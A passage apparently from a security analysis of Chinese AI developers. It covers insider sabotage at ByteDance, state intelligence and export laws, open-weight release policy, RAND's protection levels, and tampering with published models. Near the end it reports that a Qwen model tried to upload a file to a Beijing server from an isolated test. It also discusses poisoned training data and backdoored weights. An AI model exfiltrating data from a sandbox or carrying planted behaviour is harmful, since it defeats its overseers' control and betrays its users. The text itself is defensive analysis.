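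ByteDance could have caught the changes to PyTorch, whoever had made them, by checking the code against a clean copy before each run. Software can do this by calculating a short fingerprint for each file, which changes if anyone edits the file. Researchers often edit PyTorch for good reasons, so the check would have raised some false alarms, but dealing with them would have taken far less time than three months of debugging. ByteDance could also have stopped interns from logging in to other people's machines without approval.

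ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) plus expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). It is unusual for a company to sue an intern, particularly for so much, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The court ordered him to pay only 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract and to forfeit his internship pay. 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) reports that Bloomberg has seen the ruling. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

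Another Beijing case ended very differently, with an engineer at an unnamed company receiving five years and ten months in prison for damaging AI systems and having to pay about 204,000 yuan in compensation, according to 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026). DoNews says he logged in without permission to a disused group of servers in September 2024 and deleted 89 terabytes of training data, though its account is machine-written and may contain errors. The risk of prison may deter some employees in China from this kind of damage, but it wouldn't help a company notice a careful saboteur.

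ByteDance's experience resembles Google's with Linwei Ding. Each company came to suspect an insider largely by chance, then used its records to work out what he had done. A startup with poor logs might never have identified Tian, but it might also have had only one big training run, with the whole company watching it. The large Chinese groups are probably better protected than the startups against outsiders, because they have more people monitoring their networks and more experience of serious attacks. There is little evidence that they are better protected against their own staff.

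## Does the Chinese state protect AI developers or make claims on them?

The Chinese state does both, often through the same agencies. It works hard to stop AI technology, and the people who understand it, from leaving the country. It gives developers much less help with ordinary mistakes, such as DeepSeek leaving a database open. It also has wide legal powers to enter developers' offices, read their files and demand their help, although there is no public evidence that it has used these powers to get an AI developer's unreleased model weights.

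### The agencies

Four bodies do most of the work:

| Body | What it is | What it does for an AI developer | What it asks of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of State Security | The main civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service | Warns of spies and risky services | Help with intelligence work |
| Cyberspace Administration | The internet regulator | Sets rules on data that also apply to rivals and suppliers | Security assessments of public chatbots, answers to inquiries |
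| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | The regulator of telecoms and industry | Collects warnings of software flaws | Reports of flaws within 48 hours |
| Ministry of Public Security | The national police | Runs the graded protection scheme, investigates hacking and theft | Filings, inspections, data for investigations |

The Ministry of Commerce and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also matter. The ministry controls technology exports, and in April 2026 the commission ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup founded in China.

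The Cyberspace Administration sometimes protects users from the developers. In September 2026 it was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI over an accusation by Anthropic, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site that relayed reports from Gizmodo and Bloomberg. Anthropic said the two companies had fed their own users' conversations into Claude. Moonshot, it said, sent more than 23 million requests between May and July, and DeepSeek sent 12.1 million in 14 days of July. Some contained names, email addresses and company information. Anthropic competes with both companies, but if it is right, they sent their users' data to a foreign rival without being hacked.

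### Graded protection and warnings

Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to follow the graded protection scheme, the country's basic rules for protecting computer systems. An operator assigns each of its systems to one of five grades, based on how badly damage to the system would hurt citizens, public order or national security. It has to register systems of grade 2 and above with the police. A licensed outside assessor tests grade 3 systems every year.

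Like RAND's security levels, the national standard behind the scheme, last revised in 2019, describes each grade partly by the attacker that a system should withstand. Grade 3 systems should withstand organised outside groups with fairly ample resources, and grade 4 systems should withstand hostile organisations at the level of a state. But the standard is designed for networks in general. It has special requirements for cloud computing, mobile devices and industrial machinery, but none for model weights, so a company could pass the test while letting every researcher copy its best model.

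AI developers don't publish the grades of their training systems or their test results. In January 2025, DeepSeek's database had no password, which shouldn't pass at any grade, so the scheme evidently wasn't applied to that server. The police don't always meet their own standards either, since the page for managing the Shanghai police records was open.

The Ministry of State Security also advises developers. In June 2026 it warned them about relay services, which let Chinese programmers use foreign models such as Claude that aren't officially available in mainland China. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that some of these services kept users' data on their servers without adequate encryption. The warning is useful to a startup whose engineers might paste unpublished code into a relay, but the startup would still have to find out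 which of them are doing so.

### Travel limits

Since early 2026, some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long applied such limits to executives of state-owned companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some top academics. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials had begun to extend the limits to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, notes that the measures aren't a blanket ban on leaving and that it isn't clear whether they cover the families of everyone who needs approval.

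Separate State Council rules came into force on 15 September. These let the state stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken technology export rules in a way that might endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

Travel limits mainly protect the algorithmic insights in researchers' heads. A foreign company can't easily hire a researcher who can't leave, and a foreign intelligence service has fewer chances to approach him at a conference. The limits on families probably also make researchers who do travel less likely to stay abroad, though officials haven't given that as a reason.

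These restrictions would have been less effective against someone like Linwei Ding, who sent Google's files out over the network. They may also force ambitious researchers to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving, Bloomberg suggests. A startup that loses its best young engineers this way protects its existing secrets but loses some that those engineers would have developed.

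### Punishing theft

In June and early July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that officials had discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law. Other sources said the scope was still under discussion and that the limits might apply only to future models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

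The change could greatly raise the penalties. A Beijing court ordered Tian Keyu, the intern who disrupted training at ByteDance, to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. The National Security Law, by contrast, covers protecting the political system and the "fundamental interests of the people", according to DigiChina's translation, *National Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2015). An engineer considering selling a training method to a rival would have much more to fear from a national security charge than from a breach-of-contract claim.

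Heavier penalties deter people who expect to be caught, and ByteDance caught Tian only after weeks or months of damage. If officials treat a leak itself as an offence, a company that loses its weights through carelessness may also hide the loss instead of asking the police for help. It is unclear from the one source for this proposal whether companies would be liable or only thieves.

### The export-control proposal

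On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the official account, describes such revisions as routine since 2001 and not aimed at any country. Public comment closed on 15 November.

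Under the proposal, foreign customers could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps. The controls would apply when a company transfers the technology itself or deploys a restricted model on servers abroad. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source releases would get simplified licensing.

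Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 export bans and 26 export restrictions across all sectors. One ban covers the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data. Another covers agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the catalogue also sets thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten for capability. Its source is a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV.

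The compute threshold is high by the standards of earlier Chinese models. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The top-ten test could therefore cover efficient models that the compute test misses, which would be the ones foreign rivals most want.

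Companies have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, before the final rules. Yuyuan Tantian said in a post on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained rights to release models openly and license them overseas. Neither company immediately confirmed this. As ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the approval concerned transfers of the technology, not access to the service. If the post is accurate, both companies registered within six days, which suggests that the check was fairly light or that officials wanted to reassure the industry quickly.

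Export controls restrain companies, but they don't directly prevent theft, because thieves ignore licensing rules. Their main security benefit is indirect, in that foreign intelligence services have fewer places to steal a restricted model from if fewer foreign data centres hold copies. The controls don't prevent distillation, because customers abroad keep their API access.

### The duty to help intelligence agencies

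The best-known claim on Chinese companies comes from the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", though only "according to law". Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand "needed support, assistance, and cooperation". The law covers the Ministry of State Security and the intelligence arms of the police and the military. The translations are from *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017).

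Other articles of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) give intelligence officers practical powers. Officers with the right documents can enter restricted places, question people and take relevant files (article 16). For an AI developer, a restricted place could be the room that holds its training cluster. Officers can also requisition communications equipment and buildings, and install their own equipment if necessary (article 17). They have to return what they borrow and pay for any damage.

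The law gives companies some protection. It bars officers from exceeding their powers or disclosing trade secrets, and it lets anyone report abuses. But a company would have to report abuses by the security services to the state that runs them, and Tanner found no procedure for suspending an improper demand during a review.

China's counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, could also protect a developer that holds data related to national security. It counts stealing or illegally providing such data as espionage, according to China Daily's English text, *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023). But under article 41, internet service providers "shall provide necessary support and assistance" when state security officers investigate espionage. A company that runs a chatbot with millions of users would probably count as an internet service provider.

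The Data Security Law of 2021 limits how the security services can get data from companies. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China’s Draft Data Security Law* notes that the draft required the services to go through "strict approval procedures" and required companies to cooperate once the services had done so. The final law kept both requirements. It also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission, which protects them from some foreign demands.

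Regulators can pressure a company without using intelligence law. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in 2021 despite regulators' warnings about data security, and officials from several agencies then carried out long inspections at its offices. RANE's *Beijing passes a counterespionage law in the face of multiplying threats* (2023) reports that Didi paid a $1.2 billion fine, lost its place in Chinese app stores for 18 months and left the New York exchange. An AI startup that depends on one chatbot app might not survive a ban that long.

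### Reporting software flaws within 48 hours

Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, found that the duty covers flaws in a company's own products and in products it uses. Researchers also can't publish a flaw before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry.

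The ministry passes the reports to the police and to CNCERT/CC, the national centre for responding to computer emergencies. CNCERT/CC shares flaws with partner organisations, including the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau. A report that a company files to get a flaw fixed can therefore reach professional hackers. Cary told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that this was like making American companies report flaws to the civilian cyber agency CISA and then inviting the CIA and the National Security Agency to share its database.

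USCC's *China’s Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by a commission that advises the US Congress, states that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft found that Chinese groups used more zero-days after the rule took effect and called the rule a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The rule also helps defenders, because CNCERT/CC warns network operators of flaws early and supports those that need help.

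The ministry has enforced the rule against a major AI developer. After an Alibaba Cloud employee discovered the Log4Shell vulnerability in 2021, the company told the software's maintainers but not the ministry. The ministry responded by suspending a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud. Telling the maintainers first is normal practice elsewhere, because they can fix the flaw.

The risk to an AI developer depends on how fast it fixes security flaws. If it finds a flaw in the software that serves its models and takes 30 days to repair it, officials will know of a way into its systems for at least 28 of those days. A startup with few engineers will probably take longer to repair a flaw than Alibaba.

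### How far a company has to comply

Scholars disagree about how much the National Intelligence Law compels companies to do. Tanner reads it as a shift from defence to offence, because earlier laws mainly required people to help stop foreign spies, whereas this one requires them to help China's own intelligence work. The law doesn't define that work. It allows punishment for "obstructing" it but doesn't distinguish obstruction from failure to help, and it gives nobody an explicit right to refuse. *China's Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains*, from CSIS, another American think tank, goes further and treats the security laws together as placing private interests below those of the state.

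Gu Bin, a law professor in Beijing, holds that intelligence work under the law "must be defensive in nature" and that article 7 doesn't authorise pre-emptive spying. The Diplomat (2019) replies that this only limits when the spying can legally begin. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, made a more careful case for the narrow reading in 2024. He doubts that article 7 was meant to make people gather information, because it has no penalty of its own and article 11 describes intelligence mainly as information about foreign-backed threats to China. The phrase "according to law" also makes the article subject to limits in other laws, such as those on personal data.

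What happened to Didi and Alibaba Cloud supports Tanner's reading, though neither case involved the intelligence law. Daum's reading probably fits the law's text better. But he accepts that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, so both readings imply much the same outcome when such a request is made. They differ more on how often that happens and on whether companies have to volunteer help. Public evidence can't settle this, because article 7 also requires people to keep secret any intelligence work they know about.

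China's government probably has little need to take weights from its own developers. Many Chinese models are free to download, and for the others it could ask for access to the service. User data and algorithmic insights are more likely targets. Chat logs might show what a foreign company's engineers are working on, and a government that wants several strong developers might want one startup's training method shared with the others. There is no public record of the government taking either from an AI developer.

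### Claims by the United States

The United States also made claims on its own developers in 2026. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. The government later lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in early July Mythos was still limited to some trusted American organisations. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October, concludes that the arrangement works like a licensing system. Both governments can interrupt a developer's business at short notice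 and see models that the public can't. American companies have more room to object, since they can challenge secret demands for data in court, and Tanner notes that many have.

### Whether state help replaces a startup's own staff

In the formula used for Google DeepMind, a parent's security work counts only to the extent that it covers the AI division. The Chinese state employs far more security specialists than Google does, but only a tiny share of their work covers any one startup. That share is also concentrated on a few kinds of threat:

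| Threat | What the state adds | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign recruitment of researchers | Travel limits, warnings, investigations | Notice odd behaviour at work |
| Theft by an employee | Criminal penalties | Restrict access, keep logs and read them |
| Known software flaws | Early warnings | Install the fixes |
| Open databases and leaked keys | Rules and occasional tests | Find and close them |
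| Attacks by a foreign state | Possibly intelligence about the attackers | Almost everything else |

Preventing the sabotage at ByteDance and the open database at DeepSeek was mostly up to the companies themselves. State help therefore doesn't replace the 24 security staff that a startup would need to meet RAND's SL3.

Dealing with the state may even take up some of the developers' staff time. As a made-up example, suppose that filings, flaw reports, travel approvals and export registrations take the equivalent of four full-time employees. That would be a sixth of a team of 24 but less than 2 percent of a team of 250. Large groups such as Alibaba also have lawyers and government-relations staff to do much of this work, so the burden is greatest for the companies with the fewest staff to spare.

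The state could help most against the strongest attackers. RAND expected that even American developers would need their national security community's help to reach SL5. A 200-person startup can't learn by itself how a foreign intelligence service tampers with chips, but the Chinese agencies that carry out such operations would know. These agencies may already advise some developers in secret, but the published measures are mostly restrictions, warnings and penalties.

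### State access as another way in

Lawful access creates risks even if every official behaves properly. If officers copy a developer's weights under article 16, the copy goes to a computer that the developer doesn't control, and a foreign spy can attack that computer instead. Equipment installed in a data centre under article 17 could also give an intruder a way in. Anyone who broke into the flaw database would learn of ways into many companies at once.

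Officials can also misuse their access. An official could sell what he sees to a competitor, and the developer's logs might show nothing wrong because his access was authorized. The ban on disclosing trade secrets makes this illegal, but Google's rules also forbade what Ding did and didn't prevent it.

How much state access matters depends on whom a developer is trying to keep out. For a Chinese company worried about American intelligence, state access adds a small risk, which the benefit of the state's counter-espionage work may well outweigh. For a foreign customer worried about the Chinese state, stronger security at the developer doesn't remove the risk. Even if DeepSeek hired 100 excellent engineers, it would still have to give access to an officer with the right documents.

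## What is left to protect when a developer publishes its weights?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer has to keep that model secret. It still has to protect its unreleased models, research ideas, training data, users' data and online service. It also has to guard the published files against tampering, because thousands of users will run their own copies. Several Chinese developers publish their best models, which reduces the security they need for the models they have already released but for little else.

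### Who publishes what in late 2026

The five Chinese developers best known for open weights no longer follow the same policy. These were the latest leading models from four of them, all from 2026:

| Developer | Model | On sale from | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October | Published |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | Published by 5 November |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 | 23 November | Publication planned |
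| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Closed |

DeepSeek and Moonshot still publish their best available models. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash-1017 (TechNode, *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities*, 2026) and offers the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for almost two weeks before it put the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

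Z.ai is releasing GLM-5.4 in stages. Subscribers to its coding service got the model first (TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026)), and API customers got it on 2 December (IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026)). Z.ai had said it would open the API after a safety assessment and planned to publish the weights "responsibly" (第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026)).

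Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and promised to release its weights the following week. MiniMax also planned to publish a new model (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). But three months later, Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, although it had released those of earlier flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives several reasons why startups publish their weights. An open release attracts investors and engineers. China's startups are also short of chips, and customers who run a model on their own machines leave the developer more computing capacity to train the next one. Alibaba is well known and has a large cloud business, so these reasons probably matter less to it.

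Western companies publish weights too. In the timeline of important open models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), all four entries for 2023 come from Meta and the French company Mistral. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists new open models from the American startup Reflection and from Nvidia, which also published most of its training data. But the best Western models are closed. In September 2026, the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

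### What publication gives away

Requiring three signatures before an employee copies V4.1-Flash-1017 would not protect its published weights, because the employee could download them at home. The developer's researchers can also use the debugging software that SL3 rules out for closed weights.

A developer's best model may be one it hasn't released. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is the smallest model in a new family, and DeepSeek (2026) said in September that a larger V4.1-Pro was still to come. Z.ai's management expected to launch GLM-5.5 in December with about 3 trillion parameters, roughly four times as many as the company's existing base model (吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*).

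Some unpublished versions of a model may stay valuable after its release. Moonshot removed hacking data before it published K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). If a developer keeps an earlier version that is better at hacking, criminals would still have a reason to steal it.

Training data usually stays secret. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its data. A rival that downloads the weights can't use them to recover the training problems that the developer paid experts to write.

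Moonshot's last two models show how valuable unpublished know-how can be. Anyone could download Kimi K3 from July. In October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which it made by training K3 further. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 percent on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95 percent for K3, according to Kimi, Moonshot's product site. Everyone else had the same starting weights, so the improvement came from Moonshot's methods, data and computing power.

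Publishing weights gives away some of this know-how, because an expert can study a model and work out part of how the developer built it. Developers also choose to share methods. In October, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models. Brand and Lambert cite estimates that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of up to 90 percent with this software, and they say no leading lab had shared its equivalent before. A developer that publishes one method can still lose a lot if someone steals the next one it develops.

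Open weights can protect users' data by letting an organization such as a hospital run the model on its own computers, so that its patients' records never reach the developer. But most people use the developer's app, and publishing the weights doesn't protect their data. DeepSeek had already published R1 when Wiz found users' chats in a publicly accessible DeepSeek database. An attacker can also take the service offline or run up bills on stolen accounts, whether or not the weights are public.

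### One model from training to release

The value of stealing a model that its developer will publish depends on when the thief takes it. The developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model during training, but a thief who takes one needs chips and skilled people to finish training it. The theft is most valuable just after training ends, when the model works and nobody outside the developer has it.

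More people get access to a model as its release approaches. Testers try it, and engineers copy it to the machines that will serve customers. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3-Flash in public under a false name, Ox Alpha, before it published the weights (TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026)). Until then, outsiders could send it questions but couldn't copy it.

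Security can matter even in the last stage, when a model is on sale but its weights are not yet published. When K3.1 Pro went on sale, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had scored so well against the frontier. Moonshot therefore held, for almost two weeks, the unpublished weights of a model nearly as good as any other developer's.

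In a hypothetical case, a model finishes training on 1 March, goes on sale on 1 June and becomes free to download on 15 June, and a thief needs two weeks to get a stolen copy running. The thief's advantage ends on 15 June, when anyone can download the model. If the developer kept the model closed, the advantage would last until somebody else published an equally good one. Mozilla cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months, which, counting from the June sale date, would be around 1 October.

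| Date of theft | Thief's head start if the developer publishes | Head start if it keeps the model closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| 1 May | 1 month | 4.5 months |
| 1 June | None | 3.5 months |
| 1 July | None | 2.5 months |

In this example, publishing roughly halves the most a thief can gain, but the remaining three-month lead is still valuable. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, so a model three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. A spy agency might also want the weights early to look for weaknesses before other people start using the model.

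The opportunity also recurs with each new model. If this developer finishes a model every four months and publishes each one three and a half months after training, it has a finished, unpublished model 88 percent of the time. Z.ai may almost always have one. It published GLM-5.3 on 4 September, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, and by late November it was selling GLM-5.4 and preparing GLM-5.5.

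### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

An open developer's most valuable long-term secrets are probably its algorithmic insights. RAND's report on protecting these insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, draws on the judgement of 20 experts.

How hard an insight is to guard depends on how complicated it is, how many employees need it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can work it out from the finished product. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to steal, but more valuable insights aren't reliably more complicated. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is simple enough to explain in conversation.

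A developer can keep its weights on a few servers, but not its ideas, because researchers need to discuss them, write them down and turn them into code. Employees who leave also take what they know with them.

The report lists 44 ways to steal insights. Most also appear in RAND's list for weights, but six are new, mainly because people can pass on an idea by talking. They include:

- learning from former employees
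- drawing information out of someone in a friendly conversation
- spying on the workplace from outside
- spying on it from inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder

The sixth uses poisoned training data.

The experts thought even amateurs could use some of the 44 methods, such as finding exposed passwords, exploiting bad settings, tricking staff or tampering with free software the developer uses. They worried most about people, including honest employees who say too much at a conference.

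A company's own AI tools can also leak insights. A coding assistant that can read all of the company's code might answer an engineer's questions about parts the engineer isn't supposed to see. An attacker who took over that engineer's account could get the same answers.

### What RAND proposes at each level

RAND calls its scale for insights ISL1 to ISL5. Each level includes the measures below it and assumes that the company also meets a suitable security level for its weights. These are some of the additions:

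| Level | Added measures |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal tests, intrusion detection, attack monitoring on important computers |
| ISL2 | Encrypted disks, sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, labels on sensitive documents, no personal devices for AI research, screening of new staff, software that looks for unusual behaviour |
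| ISL4 | Two people for access to the most sensitive insights, soundproofed and shielded rooms, travel rules, false documents to trace leaks |
| ISL5 | Networks cut off from the outside, government-style clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

The main idea is compartmentalisation, which means dividing research so that no single employee knows everything. At ISL2 this is an informal habit. At ISL3 each compartment has a list of members, and software controls who can open its files. By ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

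Dividing work into compartments is awkward for AI research because improvements often come from combining ideas about data, model design and training. It would be especially awkward at a startup with 200 employees, where the same few people may work on all three. The experts agreed that compartments are needed but disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worthwhile. Most of those with an intelligence background considered shielded rooms essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were.

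China's developers may meet some requirements of the higher levels while missing more basic ones. The state's travel limits resemble a measure that RAND first calls for at ISL4, yet DeepSeek's exposed database lacked far more basic protection. ISL4 also bans AI coding assistants that run outside the company, which would rule out the relay services that some Chinese programmers use.

### Tampering with published models

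A saboteur who alters an open model can reach very many people. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, takes these figures from a Hugging Face report. Downloads can outnumber users because one company's software may fetch the same file many times. But Alibaba's Qwen team counts more than 300,000 models that other people have built on Qwen, and a flaw hidden in Qwen could pass into some of them.

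The *Artifacts Hub* lists 410,100 downloads of GLM-5.3 in its first 30 days or less, an average of at least 13,670 a day. At that rate, if someone had replaced the files with altered ones for three days, about 41,000 downloads would have contained the altered version.

A saboteur could break into the developer's Hugging Face account after release and swap the files. Users can detect this by comparing each file's fingerprint with one the developer has published elsewhere, unless the saboteur has changed that too. Some file formats for weights can also carry hidden programs that run when a user opens the file. Users can avoid this danger by choosing a format designed to hold only data, such as Safetensors, which DeepSeek uses.

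Neither precaution helps if someone inside the company tampered with the model before release. If a saboteur poisons the training data or changes the weights, the developer will publish the tampered version. Every fingerprint will match, and the harmful behaviour may be in the weights themselves, where no file format can exclude it. The sabotage at ByteDance shows that an insider can interfere with training for weeks before anyone notices.

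Publishing weights also makes mistakes harder to undo. A closed developer can replace a faulty model on its own servers for all its customers within hours. An open developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Outsiders do have a better chance of finding a problem in an open model because they can examine it as closely as they like, though they may still struggle to identify the cause.

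In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Stan mentions the report in connection with the extra safety work on Qwen4-Max. The attempt could have resulted from sabotage, a deliberate choice by the developer or an accident of training, and the model's behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which. A developer with complete records of its data and training runs could at least investigate the cause.

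Rivals can also have strategic reasons to sabotage developers that publish their weights. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force that aims to make SL5 possible for American labs, argues that those labs would need protection even if China caught up and published its models, because close competitors have more reason to sabotage each other. The same argument applies to DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose rivals could gain by spoiling a training run even though the finished model would be free. Thiergart adds that stolen insights help a saboteur choose where to attack, so a leak of research ideas can also threaten a model's integrity.

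### How much security an open developer can save

A developer that publishes its weights doesn't need to limit copying of the released models, watch for distillation of them or worry about which cloud companies hold them. This reduces its security work, which matters especially for a startup with few engineers.

Publishing weights saves less on security than it seems to, because most security measures protect several assets at once. Hardware keys, careful logs and staff checks protect unreleased models, research code and users' chats, so a company still needs all of them after publishing an older model. An open developer also needs stronger checks on the files it releases, while a closed developer needs such checks only on its own servers.

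A company that relies on openness may also change its mind. Alibaba promised in August to publish its flagship model, then kept the next one closed in November. A company can change its release policy quickly, but RAND expects that some of the measures needed to stop state attackers will take years.

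## Do leaked keys and open databases show how well model weights are guarded?

A public security lapse is weak evidence about how well a developer guards its model weights. xAI's leaked keys and DeepSeek's open database exposed no weights, as far as anyone has reported, and neither did three lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026. Careless organisations have more security incidents on average, so a lapse should make outsiders somewhat more worried about the weights. It should worry them a lot only if the exposed system leads to the weights or the developer responds badly.

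### The argument from lapses to weights

The usual argument has two premises:

1. Public lapses reveal a company's general security discipline.
2. The same discipline governs how the company protects its weights.

If both are true, a company with public lapses probably protects its weights poorly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* makes roughly this argument about Anthropic, saying that the company's mistakes in early 2026 "demonstrate a low baseline security posture".

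Discipline here means doing routine work reliably, such as keeping a list of every server, installing fixes, cancelling old keys and reading alerts. The argument is appealing because a company that forgets a database of chat logs might also forget a server holding a recent model.

The first premise fails if lapses depend mostly on luck, company size or how hard researchers look. The second fails if a separate team guards the weights under much stricter rules. Outsiders also tend to find only systems exposed to the internet, and the machines that store model weights shouldn't be exposed to it.

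### Whether lapses reveal general discipline

The first premise has decent support from outside the AI industry. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) studied nearly 37,000 organisations using 2015 data from BitSight, a company that sells security ratings. It measured three kinds of carelessness visible from outside: file sharing over BitTorrent, faulty encryption, and risky services left open to the internet. The last group includes databases that anyone can connect to, like the one DeepSeek left exposed. The study then counted infections by botnets, networks of hijacked computers.

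All three kinds of carelessness were associated with higher infection rates. For example, organisations with no faulty encryption certificates had 14 percent fewer infections than those where a quarter of the certificates were faulty. An expired certificate is unlikely to cause an infection directly, so Edwards and colleagues suggest that the two problems have a common cause, which they call "security immaturity".

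The link is far from perfect. The study's measures left more than half of the variation in infection rates unexplained, and the effect of risky open services varied a lot between industries. Organisations with infections had no more errors in their encryption settings than those without.

AI companies leak secrets so often that one leak is weak evidence about any of them. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found verified secrets from 65 percent of the private companies it examined on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading AI startups that includes Anthropic. It left out the few with no presence on GitHub. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) covered the results that November. Wiz searched the companies' current public code, old versions of it, deleted copies and activity logs, as well as the personal accounts of employees and contributors. It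 also looked for types of key that ordinary scanners miss.

That figure limits how much a leak can reveal about a company's model security. Suppose half of these companies protect their models poorly. Of every 100 companies, 65 leaked a secret, so even if all 50 poorly protected companies were among them, they would make up only 77 percent of the leakers. If instead 75 percent of the poorly protected companies and 55 percent of the others leaked, which also gives 65 overall, learning that a company had leaked a secret would raise the probability that it protects its models poorly only from 50 to 58 percent.

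Wiz searched unusually hard, though, and a leak that a routine scan can find, like xAI's first one, is probably a worse sign.

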